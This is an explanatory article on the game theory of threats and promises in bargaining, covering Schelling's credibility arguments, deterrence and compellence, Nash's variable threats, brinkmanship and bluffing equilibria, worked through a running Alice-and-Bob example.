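# Threats and promises in bargaining: why many threats go unfulfilled, and who gets threatened

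## What counts as a threat, a promise and an unfulfilled threat

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it does what is demanded, and a promise is a declared intention to benefit another party if it does what is asked. Unions and employers, governments, kidnappers, rival firms and parents all use both. The threatener makes the threat, and the target receives it. The target either complies with the demand or defies it. If the target defies it, the threatener may execute the threat by inflicting the announced harm. Doing so usually harms the threatener too, and this loss, including any retaliation, is called the execution cost.

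Much of the modern analysis goes back to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. He treated most conflicts as bargaining, in which each side's success depends on what the other decides and there is usually some outcome both want to avoid. He drew on game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices. Threateners often do not carry out their threats. The target may have given in, or the threatener may never have meant the threat or may have thought better of it.

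### Warnings, commitments and brute force

Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) class threats and promises together as conditional moves: a threat is a pledge to punish the opponent if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to reward it if it acts in line with them. The condition has to concern the opponent's conduct. "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" is grammatically conditional, but it does not seem to aim at getting anyone to do anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out.

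A commitment is a step that binds a party to a later action it might otherwise not take, and it need not be conditional. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window will go straight whatever the other does. According to the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*, such a move works only if the other driver can see it and the first cannot reverse it. In Schelling's account, an unconditional commitment fixes what a party will do, as if it had moved first, whereas a threat fixes how it will react once the other has moved. A threatener may also try to commit itself to that reaction, and much of the theory concerns how it could do so.

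Schelling also distinguished threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police would want to do so anyway if the trespasser stayed. If he says instead that he will shoot, he is describing something he would probably much rather not do. Schelling reserved the word "threat" for the second case because the target needs some further reason to believe it, whereas a warning only conveys true information about the speaker's incentives. People ordinarily call both threats, and there is a case for this wider usage, since a target often cannot tell which of the two it is facing. The distinction then becomes a question of credibility, meaning how strongly the target believes that the threatener would follow through.

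Brute force also differs from a threat, because it takes or holds a thing without needing the other side to choose anything, whereas a threat can work only through the target's decision. Schelling draws this contrast in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, and prisons illustrate it. A government that jails burglars to keep them off the streets will judge its success by how many it has locked up, while one that uses the prospect of jail to deter burglary will judge it by how few it has to lock up. A threat therefore requires that the target can avoid the harm by complying, and that the threatener wants compliance more than it wants to do the harm. A party that wanted most of all to hurt the other would do so without threatening first.

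### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

A deterrent threat is meant to stop a party from acting, while a compellent threat is meant to make it act. Schelling introduced the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*. The two kinds of threat differ mainly in who has to make the next move. If I park my car across your path, I can sit still, and any collision will be your decision. If you want to frighten me out of the way, you have to drive at me, and to be believed you must be going too fast to stop. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can always comply tomorrow, and it must specify how much the target has to do. "Go back" is less clear than "stop where you are" because the target also needs to know how far to go.

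A single dispute can involve both deterrence and compellence. In 1962, American statements failed to deter the Soviet Union from placing missiles in Cuba, so President Kennedy had to compel it to remove them. He chose a naval blockade, which Schelling thought fortunate because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the ships were in position, they could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether its freighters would sail on.

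Promises can also be used either to deter or to compel. Slantchev's example is North Korea's nuclear programme, which other states could try to prevent or end by offering aid or threatening to cut it off. He argues that, in practice, threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence. A state that promises aid for every year without an attack has to keep paying, and the aid may strengthen the opponent it was meant to restrain. If the state instead promises aid in return for dismantling the programme, the opponent has a reason to provide evidence that it has done so.

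Every threat also implies a promise, called the assurance, that a target who complies will be spared. "One more step and I shoot" can stop a person only if he believes that he will not be shot for standing still. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Myerson (2018) expresses the deterrent value of a threat as proportional to p − q, where p is the probability that the threatener punishes a target who defies and q is the probability that it punishes one who complies. A government that would punish defiance with probability 0.9 and compliance with probability 0.8 is much more frightening than one that would punish defiance with probability 0.4 and never punish compliance, but it therefore has less influence because its p − q is smaller.

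In one of the small games in Schelling's book, a threat fails because it comes without an assurance. The target gets 5 for defying if it goes unpunished and 1 if the threatener punishes it. It gets 4 for complying if the threatener then holds back, and 0 if the threatener takes advantage of it, which the threatener would prefer to do. With only a threat, the target expects 0 from complying and 1 from defying, so it defies. If the threatener can also bind itself to hold back, the target expects 4 from complying, so it complies.

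Supplying both the threat and the promise can be hard. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to a 2025 book on coercion, Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a threatener takes to make its threats more severe and believable tend to weaken the target's belief that compliance will end the matter. Professing goodwill does not solve this problem. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* notes that a coercer does intend to threaten the target and can credibly promise only that the harm depends on what the target does.

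### Worse off than what?

The definitions so far rest on "harm" and "benefit", which both involve a comparison. Philosophers have argued over the right point of comparison since Robert Nozick's 1969 account of coercion. The great majority of later accounts follow Nozick's approach, according to *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010). The debate has produced two candidates, which *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* (E-International Relations) calls the predicted baseline and the moral baseline. A proposal is a threat on the predicted baseline if it would leave the target worse off than in the normal course of events, and on the moral baseline if it would leave the target worse off than it is entitled to be.

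Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer can depend on whether we compare it with what normally happens or with what the parties owe each other. A gunman's demand is a threat by either comparison, but a strike notice may not be. A union that announces a stoppage unless wages rise would make the employer worse off than in an ordinary week, which looks like a threat. But if the workers owe the employer no labour beyond their current contract, the same notice is an offer to keep working at a higher wage. Similarly, a foreign aid donor who says that aid will stop unless the recipient changes its policy threatens a loss compared with last year, but if the donor never owed the money, it has only attached a condition to a gift.

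Sometimes nobody can say what the predicted baseline is. In an example from Schelling, the American agency running the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for rebuilding Europe, declared in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to countries without them. Because the agency had not yet fixed the base figures, no recipient could have worked out afterwards whether its allotment included a reward or a penalty. Schelling thought the plan lacked plausibility for that reason. A party that can choose the status quo can also choose whether its response counts as a reward or a punishment. Slantchev advises a state that wants to deter to make the status quo pleasant, so that its response to misconduct counts as punishment, and a state that wants to compel to make it unpleasant, so that relief counts as a reward.

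Another approach focuses on the party making the demand rather than on the target's position. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts a bookseller with a gunman. An offer to sell a copy of *On Liberty*, at any price, leaves the customer no worse off than before, so it is not coercive under an account centred on the target. An account centred on the coercer would depend on what gunmen are able to do to people and how likely this one is to do it. These facts matter a good deal for predicting what happens after a threat, whatever their importance in moral philosophy.

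A narrower baseline is probably enough for studying bargaining. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann suggests comparing a proposed act with a "default option", which he tentatively defines as what a party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. If a donor announces that it will stop paying, and would stop in any case because a misused grant is worth nothing to it, the announcement is a warning. If the donor would rather keep paying and speaks of stopping only to change the recipient's policy, it is making a threat. The same test applies to strikes. It does not settle who is in the right, and it requires guessing at motives that the parties have reason to hide.

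Using this default, Baumann distinguishes trade, extortion and retaliation. In trade, both parties change what they do and both end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one party threatens to push the other below the default unless the other hands something over, and the threatener usually gains nothing from carrying out the threat. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other party. People tend to condemn extortion and accept proportionate retaliation. Baumann's explanation is that most parties would be better off without extortion, while the prospect of retaliation can keep parties cooperating.

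His own hard case is a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so the law is technically extortion, yet nearly everyone gains from living under it. Myerson raises a further complication in disputes between states. When one government wants to deter an act, its adversary may see that act as punishment for something the first government did earlier.

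### Alice, Bob and the button

Baumann uses an example simple enough to solve completely. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Alice first decides whether to threaten Bob. If she does, Bob pays or refuses, and Alice then decides whether to press. If we ignore for now the chance that she presses even after Bob has paid, the game can end in four ways.

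| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. If Bob has refused, Alice keeps $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she doesn't, so she doesn't press it. Bob can foresee this, so he expects to keep $9,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses, and he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she expects to gain nothing from the threat. The threat is non-credible because, once Bob had refused, Alice would do better not to carry it out.

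Another pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium but is not subgame perfect. Alice plans to threaten Bob and to press the button if he refuses, and Bob plans to pay. Given Bob's plan, Alice collects $11,000 without having to press the button. Given Alice's plan, Bob ends up with $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses. Neither can gain by changing plan alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. But paying is Bob's best choice only if Alice would press the button after a refusal, and she would not. Subgame perfection rules out such cases by requiring the plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that begins at a point where the player to move knows all that has happened so far, including points that the players never reach. Alice's plan fails this requirement at the point where Bob has refused.

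Backward induction leaves open whether Alice will make her threat or keep quiet. *Strategic moves and commitment* shows why with a similar case, in which a customer threatens to complain about poor service. The customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from letting the matter drop, while the company earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good. The company provides bad service whether or not it hears the threat. Since making an empty threat does not lower the customer's payoff, the game has two subgame-perfect equilibria, one with the threat and one without.

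The $500 cost of pressing the button also makes Alice's assurance more credible. If Bob paid, pressing it would still cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so he could trust her not to press it for the same reason that he can doubt her threat. He would have less reason to trust her not to come back for another $1,000. Retaliation would further weaken the threat. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, her execution cost rises from $500 to $2,500, and the harm to Bob rises to $11,000, assuming he can lose more than he has.

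All this assumes that Alice and Bob meet only once, that each knows what the other stands to lose, and that Alice cannot bind herself beforehand. If Bob were unsure whether pressing would leave her worse off, he might pay. A bluff, which is a threat that the threatener would not carry out if defied, could then succeed.

### Three ways a threat can end

The table contains the three possible endings of a threat: the target complies, the target defies and the threatener backs down, or the target defies and the threatener executes the threat. The threat goes unfulfilled in the first two cases, either because Bob pays and the condition for pressing the button is never met, or because he refuses and Alice backs down even though the condition is met. If Bob paid and Alice pressed the button anyway, she would be breaking her assurance rather than executing her threat.

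Backing down can be harder than the example suggests. Schelling describes a stage after a threat has been defied, when it has failed in its purpose and the threatener's commitment is the only remaining reason to carry it out. Both parties would now like to undo that commitment, but they disagree about how, because each way of undoing it leads to a different settlement. They may fail to undo it at all, so the threatener may carry out the threat even though neither side wants that.

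The ending also doesn't reliably show whether a threat was sincere or a bluff. A bluff that works ends in compliance and looks just like a sincere threat that works. When a threat is meant to deter, an observer may not even be able to tell whether the target complied or never intended to act. The Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. But, as Schelling remarks, it never had to concede that NATO had kept it from conquering Western Europe, and no one can be sure that NATO did.

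## Why successful threats go unexecuted while successful promises must be kept

If Bob pays, Alice has what she wanted and no reason to press the button. If she had instead promised him $500 for a favour and he had done it, she would owe him the money. Schelling concluded that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. The idea goes back to his 1956 article *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

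Let p be the probability that the target complies, and q the probability that the threatener executes the threat if the target defies it. (Myerson's formula used the same letters for other things.) The threatener pays the execution cost c only if the target defies the threat and the threatener executes it, so the threat costs (1 − p)qc on average. A promise of a reward r costs pr on average if the promiser always keeps its word. With p = 0.9, q = 1, and both c and r at $500, the threat costs $50 on average and the promise $450.

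When compliance is unlikely, the threat costs more than the promise. At p = 0.3 the threat costs $350 and the promise $150, because most targets turn the promise down and collect nothing. With these values of q, c and r, the two cost the same at p = 0.5.

The asymmetry also affects how much money a party needs. If Alice faced a hundred Bobs and nine in ten would comply, she could threaten them all and expect to press the button ten times, at a total cost of $5,000. Promising each of them $500 for complying would cost her about $45,000, and she has only $10,000.

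A promiser has to deliver after it has already got what it wanted, so it is tempted to cheat, and the other party may not trust it. Slantchev points out that threats share this weakness, since following through leaves the party that made the threat or promise worse off. Courts can help with promises. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Without a court, the parties can sometimes divide a promise into instalments. Two donors who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may each fear that the other will hold back. If they take turns making small contributions, neither ever risks more than one of them.

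Klein and O'Flaherty's (1993) *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* puts Schelling's two concepts into formal game theory. Successful threats and promises differ in whether the costly action lies on the path of play, the sequence of moves the players actually make. When Bob gives in to Alice's threat, the path ends with his payment and never reaches the point where she would have to press the button. When he accepts her promise, the path runs through his favour to the point where she has to pay him. She would rather keep her money at either point, so neither plan is subgame perfect unless she can bind herself. If she binds herself and Bob complies, only the promise makes her do something she would rather not do. So when Bob complies, he finds out whether she was sincere only if she made a promise.

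### What a low rate of execution means

If targets comply with a threat with probability p, and the threatener punishes defiance with probability q, the share of all threats that are executed is (1 − p)q. This share can be small because targets usually comply or because the threatener rarely punishes defiance. Suppose two governments each make 1,000 threats and execute 20 of them, or 2%. The first gets compliance 980 times and punishes all 20 targets that defy it. The second gets compliance only 200 times and punishes 20 of the 800 targets that defy it.

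Compliance also depends on the chance of execution. Schelling remarks that the more certain it is that a threatener would follow through, the less likely the threatener is to have to do so. Suppose a threatener follows through with probability q when a target refuses, and targets comply with the same probability. The share of threats executed would then be q(1 − q). This is zero for a threatener that never follows through, rises to 25% for one that does so half the time, and falls to zero for one that always does.

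Dividing the number of executed threats by the number of defied ones can give a misleading estimate of q if threateners differ and targets can partly tell them apart. Suppose that 500 threateners would always follow through and 500 never would, and that targets comply with 98% of the first group's threats and 20% of the second's. Targets then defy 10 threats from the first group and 400 from the second. Only 10 of these 410 threats, about 2%, are executed, although half of the threateners would always follow through.

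### Nash's variable threats

Threats can also affect a settlement without making a particular demand. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to include threats. *The Strategy of Conflict* contrasts its own kind of threat with Nash's, in which the threatener insists only on reaching some agreement and uses the threat to change what happens if there is none.

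*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) sets out the order of play in Nash's bargaining game. Each party first chooses a threat, then learns the other's threat and states a demand. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise they carry out their threats, and the result is called the disagreement point. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, because neither party gains by changing a demand that exactly fits what the other has left. To select one, Nash replaced the sharp limit on what is available with a gradual one, so that a slightly excessive demand was merely risky, and then studied what happened as the limit became sharp again. He also derived a solution from axioms about the properties it should have, and described both methods in a 1950 version of his paper for the RAND Corporation.

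When the parties can pay each other and value every dollar equally, the solution gives each of them its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement saves. Suppose that they would have M between them if they agreed, and that otherwise Alice would have a and Bob would have b. Alice then gets

a + (M − a − b)/2 = (M + a − b)/2,

and Bob gets (M − a + b)/2. Alice gains from any threat that raises a − b, including one that makes her own a smaller, provided that it makes b smaller still. Bob wants a − b to be as low as possible. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), which applies the formula to connected cars that trade priority at a junction, notes that the choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game: whatever one party gains by it, the other loses.

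Alice and Bob each have $10,000 as long as nobody presses a button. If Alice can bind herself to press hers unless they agree, the disagreement point (what each gets without a deal) is $9,500 for her and nothing for Bob. Agreement then saves $10,500. An equal split adds $5,250 to Alice's $9,500, so she ends up with $14,750, which is $4,750 more than she started with. Because they agree, she never presses the button. If she cannot bind herself, both know that she would not press it. The disagreement point is then $10,000 each, so agreement saves nothing and she gains nothing.

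Bob can use threats too. Suppose he has the button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000 to press. Suppose he can also bind himself, and can lose more money than he has.

| If they fail to agree | Alice would have | Bob would have | Settlement for Alice | Settlement for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither presses | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Only Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 | $14,750 | $5,250 |
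| Only Bob presses | $8,000 | $9,000 | $9,500 | $10,500 |
| Both press | $7,500 | −$1,000 | $14,250 | $5,750 |

Alice and Bob each get a better settlement by threatening to press their button, whatever the other does. So both make threats, and they settle at $14,250 for Alice and $5,750 for Bob. Bob's threat recovers $500 for him, although neither of them presses a button.

Bob would have done better if nobody had been able to make binding threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, shows that bargaining from Nash's threat point can leave a party worse off than in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In this example, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for neither player to press a button, and that leaves Bob with $10,000.

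Nash's theory and Schelling's also differ over whether a threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa thought that only such threats were plausible. Schelling disagreed, and one of his counterexamples is a driver in a new car who threatens to smash into an old one. Slantchev agrees with Schelling. Under Nash's rules, however, relative harm matters. Bob's threat helps him because pressing his button would cost Alice $2,000 and him only $1,000. If it would cost him $3,000, threatening to press it would make his settlement $500 worse.

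The difference comes from what the parties can bind themselves to. Nash's parties can escape their threats by agreeing on any terms, so neither can hold out for a fixed sum. If Alice could bind herself to press the button unless she received exactly $9,900, and Bob cared only about money, he would pay because he would keep $100 instead of nothing. Once he knew she was bound, her cost of pressing the button would not affect his decision. In Nash's bargain, that cost reduces her gain from $5,000 to $4,750, even though she never pays it.

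### What the argument assumes

If Alice knew exactly what Bob would accept, and Bob knew that she had bound herself, she would make only threats that worked and would never have to carry one out. In practice, as Schelling notes, a threatener may misjudge what the target wants or fail to communicate the threat. The target may also have made its own commitment and failed to announce it in time, leaving both stuck with an outcome neither wanted.

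The argument also assumes that the threatener can bind itself. In Schelling's analysis, a firm commitment is a penalty that the threatener attaches to backing down, and the penalty must exceed the cost of carrying out the threat. If Alice deposits $400 with a friend and forfeits it unless she presses the button after a refusal, she would rather lose the $400 than spend $500 on pressing. Bob can work this out, so he refuses and she loses the deposit. With a $600 deposit, pressing would be cheaper than backing down, and if Bob then paid, she would get the whole deposit back. A high execution cost can therefore rule out a threat, even if the threat would never have to be carried out, because the threatener cannot find a large enough penalty.

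Most commitments are less binding than a deposit. A party may stake its reputation, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on following through. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations bluff, and that they also make sincere threats but change their minds when the time comes. So in practice q is often between 0 and 1, and neither the target nor the threatener may know its value.

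Finally, the target has to be able to comply. A robber gains nothing by threatening a rich victim who has no money on him, unless he can hold a hostage while he waits for payment. The secret ballot similarly protects voters from coercion, because they cannot prove that they voted as told. But being unable to comply protects a target only if the threatener knows about it before committing to the threat. If Alice has already bound herself when she learns that Bob's money is locked away, p is zero and she has to press the button for nothing. Schelling warns that trying to avoid hearing a threat, for example by being out of town when the messenger arrives, is also no use if the sender has already committed himself.

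### Why not threaten the worst?

A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so the threatener has no obvious reason to choose a mild one. A promise that works must be kept, so making it larger than necessary is wasteful. If Bob would do Alice a favour for $300 and she promises him $500, she wastes $200. If the fear of losing $2,000 would make him pay her and she threatens to destroy $10,000, she wastes nothing as long as he pays. In his essay on bargaining, Schelling accepted this reasoning as far as deterrence was concerned, and considered a threat too large only if its size made it hard to believe. Threatening long imprisonment for overtime parking would be unnecessary, but it would not be expensive if nobody ever parked too long.

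Smaller threats are often more credible. A donor that threatens to end all aid after any misuse of funds may not be believed, since ending the aid would hurt both sides. A donor that threatens a small cut for every small misuse can carry out its threat without much harm to itself, and the first few cuts will persuade the recipient that more would follow. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also lists partial execution among the ways a threatener can show commitment. This method gives up some of the advantage of a successful threat, because the threatener has to bear the harm of a few cuts before the threat begins to work.

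The cost of equipment can also matter, since a threatener may have to show the weapon to be believed. Buying tear gas makes sense if it is enough to frighten someone and costs less than a grenade, but if grenades are cheaper, the larger threat costs less to make.

Schelling's main answer, though, is that the threat may fail. A threatener who might have to carry out a threat has reason to limit the harm they would suffer by doing so. The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship* concludes that the threatener should use the smallest threat that achieves its purpose. If only a large threat is available, the threatener can scale it down by leaving its execution to chance.

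For Alice, this means announcing that if Bob refuses, she will hold a lottery to decide whether to press the button. Bob loses $1,000 if he pays and, on average, q × $10,000 if he refuses. If he cares only about his average winnings, he will pay whenever q is above 0.1. But suppose there is a 70% chance that the threat fails whatever she does, perhaps because Bob never receives the message or is too stubborn to care. Alice's average gain is then

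0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × q × $500.

If Alice is certain to press after a refusal, she loses $50 on average and should not make the threat. If she presses with a probability of 12%, she gains $258 on average. The certain threat is worth making only if the chance of compliance is above one third, while a lottery with q just above 0.1 is worth making if that chance is above about 5%. For these purposes, the 12% lottery is equivalent to a smaller button that destroys $1,200 of Bob's money and costs Alice $60 to press.

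The calculation assumes that the chance of failure stays the same however large the threat is. Schelling called this assumption somewhat special and gave the example of burglars. It holds if some burglars steal for money and are all deterred by a modest chance of prison, while the rest steal for fun and are not deterred by any available punishment. If burglars vary gradually in how much they fear prison, a higher chance of conviction deters more of them. Similarly, if a threat to press with certainty raised Bob's chance of paying from 30% to 60%, Alice would gain $400 from it and should prefer it to the lottery. The smallest threat that can work is therefore not always the best one, and whether it is depends on how much a larger threat increases compliance.

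Accidents are another reason for restraint, because they make even a successful threat costly. A gun pointed at a burglar may go off before he can raise his hands, and a dog that bites trespassers may bite a visitor. Suppose the button has a one-in-ten chance of going off by itself when Alice sets it to respond with certainty, and that this chance is proportional to q. Even if Bob would always have paid, each accident costs Alice the $1,000 she would have received and the $500 for the button. Accidents therefore cost her $150 on average with the certain threat and $18 with the 12% threat.

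Slantchev describes how the American air force faced the same problem with far higher stakes. During the Cold War it kept many of its nuclear bombers in the air, and in a crisis they would set out for their targets automatically. If a message calling them back failed to arrive, they could start a war over a dispute the two governments had already settled. The air force therefore had them turn back at points outside Soviet territory unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental attack less likely but also made the response less automatic.

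### Leaving execution to chance

A lottery makes a threat believable only if the outcome is at least partly beyond Alice's control. Otherwise, if she draws the ticket that requires her to press the button, she would still rather not, because pressing it costs her $500. *Brinkmanship* defines the tactic in its title as creating a risk through a deliberate loss of control.

In Schelling's smallest example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver floors the accelerator and says he will slow down when the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. A plain threat to crash the car would be hard to believe, since the driver would die too. But at high speed he doesn't have to decide to crash, because the danger lasts as long as he keeps going. He shares the risk while the hitchhiker makes up his mind, so he needs a speed that is frightening but probably survivable. If the car were completely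 safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, he could not make this kind of threat.

*The Strategy of Conflict* applies the same reasoning to war between nuclear powers. If a government threatens all-out war over a minor attack and misjudges its opponent, it must either start the war or back down. If it instead responds with a limited war that has a one-in-twenty chance of growing into a general one, it can follow through and still probably avoid catastrophe. The opponent can end the risk by withdrawing. The threat is credible because neither government fully controls whether a limited war stays limited.

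The Cuban missile crisis gave both governments reason to fear such a loss of control. According to *Brinkmanship*, the Soviet leadership had decided by 22 October 1962, before Kennedy announced the blockade on television, that it would not let the crisis lead to war. It still ordered its commander in Cuba to prepare his troops for combat. It also twice drafted and then cancelled orders that would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion. The Americans did not know about the Soviet decision to avoid war. Both sides' actions at sea and in Cuba were less cautious than their political leaders wanted.

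A party that threatens certain punishment loses credibility if it is defied and doesn't punish. A threat to impose a risk of disaster is harder to discredit. Schelling compares an opponent who defies such a threat and escapes to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and has no good reason to think the next round is safer. If a party imposed a one-in-twenty risk every time it was defied, about 95% of its defied threats would pass without disaster, even though none was a bluff.

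## Bluffing: threats the threatener would not carry out

Alice's plain threat fails because Bob knows that pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same conclusion for any threatener who cannot commit to a threat and would lose by carrying it out. Yet people do bluff, and some of them get paid. Bone's *Modeling Frivolous Suits* examines this puzzle in American law, asking why a defendant would ever settle a weak lawsuit instead of calling the bluff of a plaintiff who would never go to trial. He finds that models in which both sides know the suit is worthless explain little, and that those in which only one side knows explain much more.

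### When every bluff works

Suppose some Alices are resolute and would press the button if Bob refused, while others are reluctant and would not. Bob cannot tell which kind he is facing. As with the lottery, he should pay if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that Alice would carry out the threat, so he would be right to pay even if nine in ten threateners were bluffing.

If at least 10% of potential threateners are resolute, every reluctant Alice can make the threat too. Bob pays everyone who threatens him, so nobody presses a button.

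Schelling describes several ways a threatener can seem resolute. It can pretend that carrying out the threat would do it little harm. It can act as if it wrongly believes this and is therefore likely to carry out the threat by mistake. Or it can pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the harm to itself, although Schelling suspected that this works best for people who really are vengeful.

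### When resolute threateners are rare

Bluffing becomes riskier when fewer than one in ten potential threateners is resolute. In an invented example, 5% are resolute. Pressing the button costs a resolute Alice $100 and a reluctant one $500. Either would lose $250, perhaps in standing, if she made the threat and then backed down. After a refusal, the resolute Alice would therefore prefer to press the button and the reluctant one to back down.

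If all the reluctant Alices made the threat, only 5% of threats would be genuine, so Bob would always refuse and each bluffer would lose $250. If none of them bluffed, every threat would be genuine, so Bob would always pay and a bluff would earn $1,000. In equilibrium, therefore, reluctant Alices bluff some of the time and Bob pays some of the time. Reluctant Alices must be indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing, and Bob between paying and refusing, since otherwise they would always choose the better option.

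Bob is indifferent when exactly 10% of the threats he receives are genuine. If reluctant Alices bluff with probability b, this means

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95b) = 0.1,

so b is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. A reluctant Alice is indifferent when bluffing gains her nothing on average. If Bob pays with probability y, this means

$1,000 × y − $250 × (1 − y) = 0,

so y is 0.2. A resolute Alice then expects 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $100 = $120 from a threat, so she always makes it.

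Of 1,000 potential threateners, all 50 resolute ones and 450 of the 950 reluctant ones make threats. Bob complies with 100 of these 500 threats and defies 400. One in ten of the threateners he defies is resolute, so 40 press the button and 360 back down. Bob therefore complies with 20% of all threats, and the threateners back down from 72% and carry out 8%.

The bluffers gain nothing on average, and they make everyone else worse off. If Bob could recognise the resolute Alices, he would pay only them, and his average loss would be $50 per potential threatener. Because he can't, half of the potential threateners threaten him, and each threat costs him $1,000 on average whether he pays or refuses, so his average loss is $500. A resolute Alice's expected gain falls from $1,000 to $120. The 40 threats that are carried out are also carried out only because Bob cannot tell genuine threats from bluffs.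 Bone sees a similar problem in court, where the most serious harm from frivolous suits is that they obstruct the settlement of legitimate ones.

If only 2.5% of potential threateners were resolute, Bob would receive half as many threats, but the share of threats ending in each outcome would stay the same. Reluctant Alices would bluff less often, so 10% of threats would still be genuine.

### Larger demands and costlier bluffs

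The 10% in Bob's calculation is the ratio of the demand to the harm. Let D be the demand, H the harm and k the cost of being caught bluffing. When the share of threateners who are resolute is below D/H, Bob complies with probability k/(D + k), and threateners carry out a fraction D/H of the threats he defies. Throughout the table, the harm is $10,000 and 5% of threateners are resolute.

| Demand | Cost of being caught | Reluctant Alices who bluff | Bob complies | Bob defies, Alice backs down | Bob defies, Alice presses |
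|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $250 | 47% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| $2,000 | $250 | 21% | 11% | 71% | 18% |
| $400 | $250 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | $125 | 47% | 11% | 80% | 9% |
| $1,000 | $400 | 47% | 29% | 64% | 7% |

Doubling the demand from $1,000 to $2,000 more than doubles the share of threats that are carried out, because Bob will consider paying $2,000 only if at least 20% of the threats are genuine. At $400, only 4% need to be genuine, so he pays everyone who threatens him. A bluffer who demands $400 therefore collects it every time, while one who demands $1,000 gains nothing on average.

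A higher cost of being caught makes Bob comply more often but does not make Alice bluff less often. Her rate of bluffing has to keep Bob indifferent between paying and refusing, and her losses do not affect his choice. This holds only while the cost is below $500. Above that, as with the $600 deposit, even a reluctant Alice would rather press the button than back down, so her threat is no longer a bluff and Bob pays.

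The illustration also assumes that both kinds of Alice demand the same sum. If each can choose her demand, her choice may show whether she is resolute. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* gives an example from 1859, when Austria demanded that Piedmont demobilise. Austria rejected a compromise under which it would also have withdrawn its own troops from the border. By passing up this easier settlement, it conveyed something about when it would fight. A large demand can therefore be more believable than the table suggests.

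### Formal models of lawsuits and crises

Miceli and Stone's *"Piggyback" Lawsuits and Deterrence* (2013) adapts Avery Katz's 1990 model of frivolous suits. Some plaintiffs would win at trial. Others are bluffers, who file in the hope of a settlement and would drop the case if offered nothing, a plan that Bebchuk also analyses. The defendant cannot tell which plaintiffs are bluffing. If the share of genuine plaintiffs is high enough, every bluffer sues and the defendant settles with everyone. Otherwise, some bluffers sue and the defendant settles some of the time. The threshold share is the settlement divided by what a trial against a genuine plaintiff would cost the defendant, which corresponds to Bob's $1,000 divided by $10,000.

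A bluffing plaintiff pays a filing fee whether or not the bluff works, whereas Alice loses her $250 only if Bob refuses. If she always paid it, Bob would comply 25% of the time instead of 20%. In the mixed case, the defendant's expected costs equal what it would pay if only genuine plaintiffs sued and all of them went to trial. The same is true of Bob, whose average loss of $500 is 5% of $10,000.

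A seller who knows which products are bad faces a similar problem, because buyers will ignore recommendations if too many are false. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), which describes a software agent for bargaining and persuasion games, gives a formula for the rate of false recommendations that leaves the buyer indifferent. With Bob's numbers, the formula also gives 0.47.

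*Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform* (Schultz 1999) models a crisis between two states. One state demands something the other holds, and the target concedes or resists. If the target resists, the first state either fights or backs down. Backing down carries a political penalty, *a*, measured relative to the value of the thing in dispute. When some but not all of the potential bluffers make threats, the target resists with probability 1/(1 + *a*). Alice's $250 is a quarter of her demand, so *a* is 0.25 and Bob refuses with probability 0.8.

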